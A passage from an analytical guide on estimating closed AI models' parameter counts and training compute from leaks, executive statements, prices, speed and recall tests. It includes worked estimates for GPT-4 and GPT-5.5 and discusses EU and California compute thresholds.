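| Training compute | 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 277B × 13T = 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training cost at $1 per chip-hour | About $63 million | 25,000 chips for 90–100 days = $54–60 million |

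Most of the figures fit well, but the thread lists 560 trillion FLOP for the forward pass when the correct figure is 560 billion. It has the same error for a dense model of the full size, listing 3,700 trillion FLOP instead of 3,700 billion. Somebody evidently confused the units, which doesn't cast much doubt on the parameter counts.

The chip-time formula gives a second calculation of the training compute. According to the thread, OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the middle values give

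25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The low values give 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the high values 2.4 × 10²⁵. This agrees closely with the figure from parameters and tokens, but the two estimates may not be independent. Dividing 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the peak output of 25,000 A100s gives a utilisation of 32% over 100 days and 35% over 90 days, which is almost exactly the leaked range. Somebody may have worked out the leaked utilisation from the other numbers, in which case the second calculation only reverses theirs.

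The split of parameters between experts and attention raises a similar doubt. A standard layer has 4h² parameters in attention and 8h² in its feed-forward block, where h is the width. With 120 layers and a width of 10,752, these formulas give totals of 55.5B for attention and 111.0B for one feed-forward block per layer. Both totals match the leaked figures, although OpenAI may have used standard proportions.

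But the thread also claims that GPT-4 uses multi-query attention, a design that saves memory by sharing parts of the calculation and has only about 2h² attention weights per layer. That would make the attention figure about 28B at the same width, not 55B. Somebody who knew the width or the expert size may have filled in the 55B from the textbook formula. Using 28B instead would reduce the active size by only 10% and the total by under 2%.

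If the numbers in a leak are consistent with each other, nobody garbled them badly in passing them on, but they may still be false. Anyone who invents a parameter count and a token count can calculate matching compute, cost and chip-days in a few minutes, and an honest analyst who starts from one wrong input will also produce a consistent set of wrong numbers. Confirmation has to come from something that doesn't depend on the leak, such as a second insider or a measurement.

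The thread makes it hard to tell which numbers came from insiders. It labels the mixture-of-experts design "Confirmed" but introduces the 1.8T total with "We believe". The writer is "not sure 100%" whether OpenAI used speculative decoding, and presents a theory about college textbooks in the training data as opinion. Later accounts often repeat the parameter counts without these differences in confidence.

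### How well outside evidence fits

The hardware in the leak is plausible for the time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, when the A100 was Nvidia's leading data-centre chip. The leaked compute is about 68 times that of GPT-3, short of the 100-fold increase that Patel and Wong say OpenAI had aimed for.

Patel and Wong also argue from speed that only part of GPT-4 is active for each token. A fast reader needs about 33 tokens per second. A dense model with 1T parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits, all of which must be read from memory for each token. Eight H100s can read 26.8 terabytes per second, so they could produce at most 13 tokens per second for one user. Yet OpenAI served GPT-4 at reading speed on older A100s, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens.

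The explanation works, but it assumes that the model has over a trillion parameters. A dense model with 280B parameters would pass the same speed test, so the test result is consistent with the leaked number of active parameters but doesn't show that the other 1.5T exist.

Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 entry as Speculative, which means a range of 7 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP around the leaked compute figure. The leak's own inputs vary by only about 12% either way. Epoch AI's range is wider because it reflects doubt about whether the secondhand reports are right at all.

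Outside evidence can narrow the wide range somewhat. A GPT-4 training run at the upper end would have needed about 775,000 A100s for 95 days, nearly eight times as many chips as xAI's Colossus cluster had two years later. The lower end is only about twice GPT-3's compute, which is hard to reconcile with how much better GPT-4 was.

### Nvidia's 1.8T model

Eight months after the SemiAnalysis report, a more authoritative source, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, gave the same total. At Nvidia's conference in March 2024, he said that OpenAI's latest state-of-the-art model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters, according to Chiang's transcript in *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. A slide labelled a model "GPT-MoE-1.8T".

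Huang did not name GPT-4 in that passage, but AIwire (2024) added the name in its report of the speech. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) found a more direct link in a post by Jim Fan, an Nvidia research manager who had been OpenAI's first intern. Fan wrote that "GPT-4-1.8T" could finish training in 90 days on 2,000 of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Windows Report also notes that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the figure, but this means little because OpenAI had already said it would not disclose the model's size.

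Nvidia had better access than Hotz to information about OpenAI's models, because OpenAI trains them on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia's engineers have good reasons to learn how large they are. But the 1.8T figure was already on Twitter by then, and Nvidia needed a large example to show why customers should buy bigger chips. Nvidia also uses GPT-MoE-1.8T as an example in a technical article about its GB200 servers, and its documentation cites it as a typical trillion-parameter model. Nvidia could have based these examples on a well-known rumour as easily as on inside knowledge.

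Huang's other numbers don't establish where the figure came from. He mentioned "several trillion tokens" of training text, while the leak gives 13 trillion. He put the training compute at 30 to 50 billion quadrillion operations, or 3 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1.4 to 2.3 times the leaked amount. Multiplying 6 by the total parameter count and by 3 to 5 trillion tokens gives roughly that range. That is the wrong calculation for a mixture of experts, so Huang was probably giving a rough illustration rather than OpenAI's actual figures.

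Another Nvidia comparison comes closer to the leak. According to ETCentric's *GTC*, training a 1.8T model would have taken 8,000 chips of the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100. If that run also lasted 90 days and used 16-bit numbers, 35% utilisation would give the leaked total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The thread had made a similar comparison, with about 8,192 H100s for 55 days. Nvidia may have known the true compute or started from the published figures.

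Huang's statement still raises the probability that the total is about right. If the rumour were wrong by a factor of five, Nvidia would probably have known, and its chief executive would have had little reason to repeat it to customers who knew better. The label also supports the claim that the model is a mixture of experts, but the figures of 16 experts, 120 layers and 13T tokens still depend on the SemiAnalysis report.

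### Varying answers at temperature zero

A 2023 blog post seemed to prove that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts by showing that its answers varied even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

The post's explanation was mixture-of-experts (MoE) routing. Many MoE systems limit how many tokens from a batch each expert can process. If too many are assigned to one expert, the system sends some to other experts or skips that step for them. One user's answer can then depend on which other users' requests are in the same batch.

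This mechanism is real, but it isn't needed to explain the variation. A later study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), concluded that nearly all providers' answers vary mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, keeps changing. Batch size affects the arithmetic even in a model without experts.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

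LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the programs running on the chip split long sums differently depending on the batch size. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens ranks first when their scores are almost equal. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may be quite different.

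Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation by rewriting the affected operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Dense models use these operations too. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before the change and identical outputs after it. The test model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, is a mixture of experts, so having experts doesn't by itself make answers vary. Morph puts the overhead of full consistency at about 34%, which helps to explain why providers tolerate the variation.

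Users had also noticed varying answers at temperature zero from GPT-3, which is a dense model. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues describe the problem as common among users of hosted models in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. We should therefore expect varying answers from GPT-4 whether or not it is a mixture-of-experts model, so they provide almost no evidence about its design. The post's conclusion may well be true, but the support for it comes from the leak and from Nvidia.

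### Sizes quoted in research papers

A research paper can make a rumour look like a finding, especially if the researchers work for a company close to the developer. CodeFusion, the Microsoft paper whose authors had taken gpt-3.5-turbo's size from a Forbes article, was one case. Another came in December 2024, when Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, introduced a test of whether language models can find errors in clinical notes. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, listed approximate sizes for the models it tested:

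| Model | Size in the paper | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76T | Equals Hotz's 8 × 220B |
| GPT-4o | 200B | Equals Erdil's estimate from speed and price |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175B | Erdil guessed 400B |
| ChatGPT | 175B | Equals the published size of GPT-3 |
| o1-preview | 300B | No published figure |
| o1-mini | 100B | No published figure |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8B | No published figure |

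Ben Abacha and colleagues wrote that most of the figures in the list were estimates, included to give context for the models' performance. Many readers still took the list for a leak because Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. In a January 2025 revision, the researchers explained that they had taken the sizes only from public articles, including one on LifeArchitect.ai, and could not vouch for their accuracy.

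The paper is about medical errors and its results don't depend on the model sizes, so the team had no reason to investigate them. The paper also lists GPT-4o-mini under GPT-4o's version name, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, which suggests that nobody checked the model descriptions closely.

The 175B figure for ChatGPT conflicts with a measurement. If the team tested gpt-3.5-turbo, its width is at most about 4,650, and a standard dense model of that width would need about 670 layers to reach 175B parameters, compared with 96 in GPT-3. The other sizes are unconfirmed because the developers have not published them. Anyone who cites Microsoft for GPT-4o's 200B is most likely citing Erdil indirectly, so the two sources count as one.

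### Statements by executives

Executives have access that most leakers lack, but they speak loosely and often have something to sell. Elon Musk, the most forthcoming of them, said at an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion.

Estimates of Grok 3's compute can't be used to check the 3T figure, because compute depends on active parameters and Musk's figure appears to be a total. Grok 4's model card gives no parameter count, so the claim remains unverified. The Grok 5 figure was a plan at the time, and a developer can change a model's size before release.

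The multiples Musk has given for the compute behind Grok 3 are also unconfirmed, and they may not all measure the same thing. Before relying on an executive's number, an outsider should check whether it refers to a model or a cluster, and to total or active parameters.

Musk's remarks about the sizes of rivals' models deserve much less weight than his remarks about Grok. Staff who move between companies may bring information, but Musk could equally be repeating a public estimate, and he benefits if a rival's model sounds bloated next to his own. Outsiders cannot confirm or refute these remarks.

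Statements about hardware have proved more reliable. OpenAI and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave consistent chip counts for GPT-6 Astra's training run, and both companies had direct knowledge, OpenAI as the buyer and Nvidia as the seller. Nvidia had an interest in advertising the sale, but OpenAI could easily have contradicted a false number.

### Court documents

Lawsuits can produce better evidence than leaks. A court can order a company to hand over internal emails and planning documents, most of which employees wrote for colleagues who would have noticed a wrong number. If such a document becomes a public exhibit, outsiders know who wrote it and when. The main risk is that it describes a planned or experimental model instead of the one the company released. Companies also ask courts to black out trade secrets, and a model's size is an obvious candidate.

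A complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, is much weaker evidence, because the plaintiff's lawyers write it before seeing the defendant's files. In its December 2023 complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI, The New York Times stated that GPT-4 has approximately 1.76 trillion parameters. That is again exactly 8 × 220B, the figure Hotz had given publicly six months earlier. The complaint therefore does not make GPT-4's size any more certain, even though a later writer could truthfully say that the number appears in court documents.

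### Leaked files and drafts

A leaked file is usually easier to test than a remark. In August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, users found what appeared to be a configuration file for the larger one. It listed 36 layers, a width of 2,880 and 128 experts per layer, four of which process each token. An expert in this design consists of three matrices, each 2,880 × 2,880, so the experts come to

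36 × 128 × 3 × 2,880² ≈ 114.7B parameters.

Within days OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which has 117B parameters in total and the same number of layers and experts as the leaked file. The attention blocks and embeddings account for the remaining 2B or so. This leak was fully confirmed, but only because OpenAI was about to publish the weights. Outsiders could do the same calculation with a similar file for a closed model, but they would have no published weights to check the result against.

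Draft announcements tend to contain less information. In March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left draft material about Claude Mythos, then unreleased, publicly accessible online. One draft described a new tier of models, larger than the company's Opus models. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the new model, which established that the material was genuine. The claim about size remains unconfirmed because Anthropic hasn't published parameter counts for Mythos or Opus. Even if it is true, "larger" could refer to total or active parameters, and the draft gave no number for either.

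## Combining the evidence and judging an estimate

An outsider may have several estimates for the same closed model, for example from its price, a recall test and a leak. Combining them can narrow the range, but only if their errors are at least partly independent.

### The procedure

1. Name the exact quantity and the exact model.
2. List the hard bounds, such as the memory of the machines that run the model.
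3. Write each estimate as a central value with a 90% interval, and convert both to logarithms.
4. Where several estimates share a source or a calibration set, keep only one.
5. Combine the rest, giving more weight to the more precise ones.
6. State what new evidence would change the answer.

Even the first step can go wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6T parameters, or 1.7T with an optional module for speculative decoding, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Ambiguity about what counts as "training" can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI would probably have reached the opposite conclusion in its comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 if it had included experiments. OpenAI and Nvidia have said that GPT-5.5 was trained on a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips. But Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) maintain in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, a SemiAnalysis report, that this refers only to post-training,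 which never reached that scale. If they are right, an estimate of pretraining compute that assumed 100,000 chips would be based on the wrong cluster.

For the third step, an interval of ±f× corresponds to a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale of

σ = log₁₀(f) ÷ 1.645

because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. Each estimate gets a weight of 1/σ². The combined value is the weighted average of the logarithms, and its standard deviation is 1 ÷ √(sum of the weights).

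Suppose two methods estimate a model's size at 1T and 2T parameters, each to within 3×. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate is 1.4T to within 2.2×, or 0.65T to 3.1T. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both methods use the same calibration models, the combined estimate is only accurate to within 2.8×, or 0.5T to 4T. Wrongly treating the errors as independent would therefore make the reported range too narrow.

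In reply to Sturgeon and Chan's *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), Li listed ten estimates for GPT-5.5, from 1.9T to 10.4T. All ten came from the same recall test answers, so they aren't independent. If they were, and each was accurate to within 3×, they would combine to 5.5T with a range of 3.9T to 7.8T. That range excludes the 1.5T that Sturgeon and Chan got from the same answers after their corrections. Testing GPT-5.5 Pro as well wouldn't help much. Li puts it at 5.3T and GPT-5.5 at 4.7T, but OpenAI describes them as the same underlying model, so the agreement only shows that the test gives repeatable results.

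If two independent estimates are each within a factor of 3 of the true value nine times in ten, they should differ by less than a factor of 4.7 equally often. The two memorisation methods give estimates for GPT-4.1 that differ by a factor of 18. Before averaging estimates that far apart, an outsider should find out whether one interval is too narrow or the methods measure different things, because averaging would hide the problem.

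### GPT-5.5's total size

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. The quantity to estimate here is the main model's total parameter count, excluding any draft model used to speed it up.

The hardware sets an upper limit on a model's size. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) says that the company designed the model for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks and serves it on them. A GB200 rack can hold about 27T parameters at 4 bits each, and somewhat fewer in practice because users' caches also take up memory.

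Speed suggests a lower but less certain limit. Artificial Analysis measured 74 to 86 tokens per second, depending on the reasoning setting. At 86, each token takes 11.6 milliseconds. If one GB200 rack reaches 30% of its peak memory bandwidth and each pass has 5 milliseconds of overhead, the rack can read at most 1.1 terabytes of weights per pass. If the batch is also large enough for the chips to read nearly every expert, this limits the model to 1.1T parameters at 8 bits or 2.3T at 4 bits. If speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, the limits rise to 5.2T and 10.3T. A working ceiling of 10T therefore seems reasonable.

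Speed is not much use beyond that. DeepSeek V4 Pro runs at 78.1 tokens per second, almost the same as GPT-5.5, but the speed of a single model varies too much for the match to mean anything. Cerebras served Kimi K2.6 at 23 times the median provider's speed, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model*. OpenAI sells a mode of GPT-5.5 that is 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the price, and says better software for dividing up requests raised generation speed by over 20%.

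The main estimate comes from the recall test. Li's revised figure is 4.7T (1.5T to 15.1T), while Sturgeon and Chan got 1.5T (256B to 8.3T). Both figures come from the same answers, so they count as one estimate. A fair compromise is their geometric midpoint, 2.6T, with the wider of the two intervals, a factor of 5.7 in either direction, which gives a range of 0.46T to 15T.

There is also a credible report from SemiAnalysis, in which Kan and colleagues say they believe that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6T total and 49B active parameters, is "meaningfully behind" the leading closed models on both counts. They also describe GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first scale-up in pretraining since GPT-4.5. They published on the day GPT-5.5 reached the API, too early to have copied Li's results. But SemiAnalysis sells a model of closed systems' architectures and may have inferred the sizes from speed and price, so using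 speed and price as separate evidence for the total could count them twice.

A remark by Bob Komin, the chief financial officer of Cerebras, adds little to the evidence on GPT-5.5's size. Zephyr (2026) quotes Komin as saying that the company serves trillion-parameter models for OpenAI's internal use and is running "OpenAI 5.4 and 5.5 with them". It isn't clear whether GPT-5.5 is one of those trillion-parameter models. According to AINews' *Cerebras' $60B IPO*, Komin was rebutting the idea that Cerebras can serve only small models, so he had a reason to emphasise size. Both accounts report the same remark, so they count as one source.

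Combining the recall estimate with the SemiAnalysis report starts with the bell curve for recall on a logarithmic scale, cut off at 10T. The part of the curve above 1.6T is then multiplied by four, on the assumption that the report was four times as likely to appear if GPT-5.5 has more than 1.6T parameters as if it has fewer. The ratio of four is a judgement, so the table also shows the two extremes.

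| Treatment of the report | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 2.3T | 0.4T–7.9T |
| Four times as likely if true | 3.1T | 0.8T–8.4T |
| Accept it as certain | 3.5T | 1.7T–8.6T |

The middle row gives a reasonable estimate of about 3T total parameters, with a range of 0.8T to 8T. The report mostly affects the lower end of that range, and the 10T ceiling mostly affects the upper end. Replacing the ceiling with the 27T memory limit would raise the upper end to about 15T.

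Larger calibration models would improve this estimate most, and another set of questions would help less. Li found that SimpleQA, an existing test of short factual questions, tracks size almost as well as his own test. But a second recall test would be biased in the same way as the first if OpenAI's training data were unusually rich in facts.

### GPT-5.5's active size

GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, which averages $7.78 per million tokens with eight input tokens for each output token. Kimi K2.6 has 32B active parameters, and its cheapest provider in the earlier comparison charged $0.84 for the same mix. These prices can be used to estimate GPT-5.5's active parameters if that provider's price is close to its cost of serving the model and cost is proportional to active parameters. The estimate is about 300B if OpenAI makes no margin and 30B if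 its margin is 90%. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 95B, and both ends of the range are within a factor of about 3.2 of it.

A model's average price also depends on the assumed mix of tokens. Artificial Analysis assumes that 70% of tokens are input that the provider has already cached, which lowers GPT-5.5's average price to $4.35. Comparing two models' average prices is fair only if both are calculated with the same mix.

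The total size only weakly supports the estimate of active parameters. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each use about 3% of their weights per token, and 3% of 3.1T is 93B, which agrees with that estimate. But both figures rely on Kimi's proportions, and the total is itself uncertain, so the agreement does not justify narrowing the range.

Training loss gives a more independent estimate. The earlier comparison with GPT-4.5 put GPT-5.5's pretraining at about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an error of up to 4× is plausible. OpenAI hasn't said how many tokens it used. Alibaba and Microsoft used about 35T for recent models, and 100T is a plausible upper figure for a larger developer. With a midpoint of 60T,

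N ≈ (9 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6 × 60 × 10¹²) ≈ 250B,

within about 4.4× once the uncertainty in the token count is included.

| Estimate | Central value | 90% interval | σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 95B | ±3.2× | 0.30 | 10.8 |
| Loss and token count | 250B | ±4.4× | 0.39 | 6.5 |
| Combined | 137B | ±2.5× | 0.24 | 17.3 |

The result is about 140B active parameters, with a range of 55B to 340B. It is consistent with the SemiAnalysis claim of more than 49B. The range is only as reliable as the guesses about margin and token count, and a leaked token count or reliable figures for OpenAI's API margin could move the central estimate substantially.

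### How much precision a legal threshold needs

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra duties for developers of such models began to apply in August 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that EU authorities can raise or lower the threshold, so anyone applying it should check the current figure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

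An outsider can calculate the chance that a model exceeds a threshold T from a central estimate C and an interval of ±f×:

probability = Φ(1.645 × log₁₀(C ÷ T) ÷ log₁₀(f))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. For an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an interval of ±3× and the EU threshold, the value in brackets is 1.645 × 0.301 ÷ 0.477 = 1.04, and Φ(1.04) is 85%. The table repeats this calculation for the three confidence grades Epoch AI uses, and adds the central estimate an outsider would need for 95% confidence.

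| 90% interval | Chance that a model estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ exceeds 10²⁵ | Estimate needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ±3× | 85% | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| ±10× | 69% | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| ±31× | 63% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

A wide interval is therefore good enough when the estimate is far from the threshold. For a regulator deciding whether to ask a developer for its records, 69% may be enough, but it would be weak grounds for accusing the developer of breaking the law.

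If GPT-5.5's pretraining took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within a factor of 4, the model is over 99% likely to exceed the EU's threshold but only 45% likely to exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. That estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which California counts. If OpenAI used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the chance of exceeding California's threshold would rise to 76%.

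Developers can estimate training compute much more accurately than outsiders because they know the inputs. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, a developer can use the chip-time formula or count operations from the architecture, usually with 6ND. It can also use another method if it judges the result accurate to within 30%. The total includes post-training and the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which outsiders' estimates often omit.

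A developer whose estimate has a 30% margin of error would be unsure whether its model exceeded the EU threshold only if the estimate fell between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For an outsider whose estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, that range is 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Many models could fall in such zones. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025 and two had exceeded 10²⁶. They forecast 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, counting a base model and its post-trained versions as one. A law that treats each version as a separate model would cover more models.

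### The methods compared

The table covers every method in the earlier sections. The errors are rough and assume a competent estimator.

| Method | What it recovers | Access needed | Typical error | Usual bias | Usable in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and running time | Training compute | Reports, filings, satellite images | 2× for a known cluster and dates; 10× or more from company totals | Too high from company totals | Yes |
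| Test scores | Training compute | API or published scores | 3× to 10× | Too high with old calibration models | Weakly, because of reasoning training |
| Training loss | Compute and efficiency combined | Developer's own figures | 4× or more for compute | Depends on the assumed efficiency gain | Only where developers publish loss |
| Speed | Upper limit on active size | API | Limit is often 5× to 50× too loose | Too high | Yes, as a rough ceiling |
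| Price | Active size | Price list | 3× to 10× | Too high if the real margin is larger than assumed | Yes, but weakly |
| Recall of obscure facts | Total size | API | 1.5× at the median for open models; 3× to 6× at the frontier | Too low for models that often decline to answer | Yes |
| Recall of famous texts | Minimum total size | API with reasoning off | Minimum was 11% to 86% of the true size in most tests | Too low | For some models |
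| Output scores | Width | Logprobs and usually logit bias | Under 2% | Slightly too low | Rarely |
| Response timing | Caching and attention design | API | No size estimate | Misses caching that the provider hides | Yes |
| Leaks and statements | Potentially anything | None | From exact to worthless | Varies with the source's motives | Yes |

Li says the recall test's interval, about 3×, is wider than that of estimates from speed and price, whose uncertainty he puts at "2×+". That comparison makes speed and price look more precise than they are, because a factor of two is likely their minimum error. Recall is usually better evidence for total size, despite its problems.

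### A checklist for someone else's estimate

- Does the figure refer to total or active parameters, or to the final training run or all development? Which version of the model does it describe?
- Does it come with a range? A range based only on the scatter around a fitted line leaves out errors from scoring choices and extrapolation.
- Can you trace each input to someone who measured it or had direct access? If two citations lead back to the same article, count them once.
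- Are the calibration models as large and as recent as the target, and did their developers use similar methods?
- Did the estimator try the method on models of known size that were not used to fit it?
- Is the figure physically possible, given the available chips, their memory and the dates?
- Which assumption affects the result most, and how far does the answer move when you change it?
- Would your decision be different at the two ends of the range? If not, you don't need a more precise estimate.
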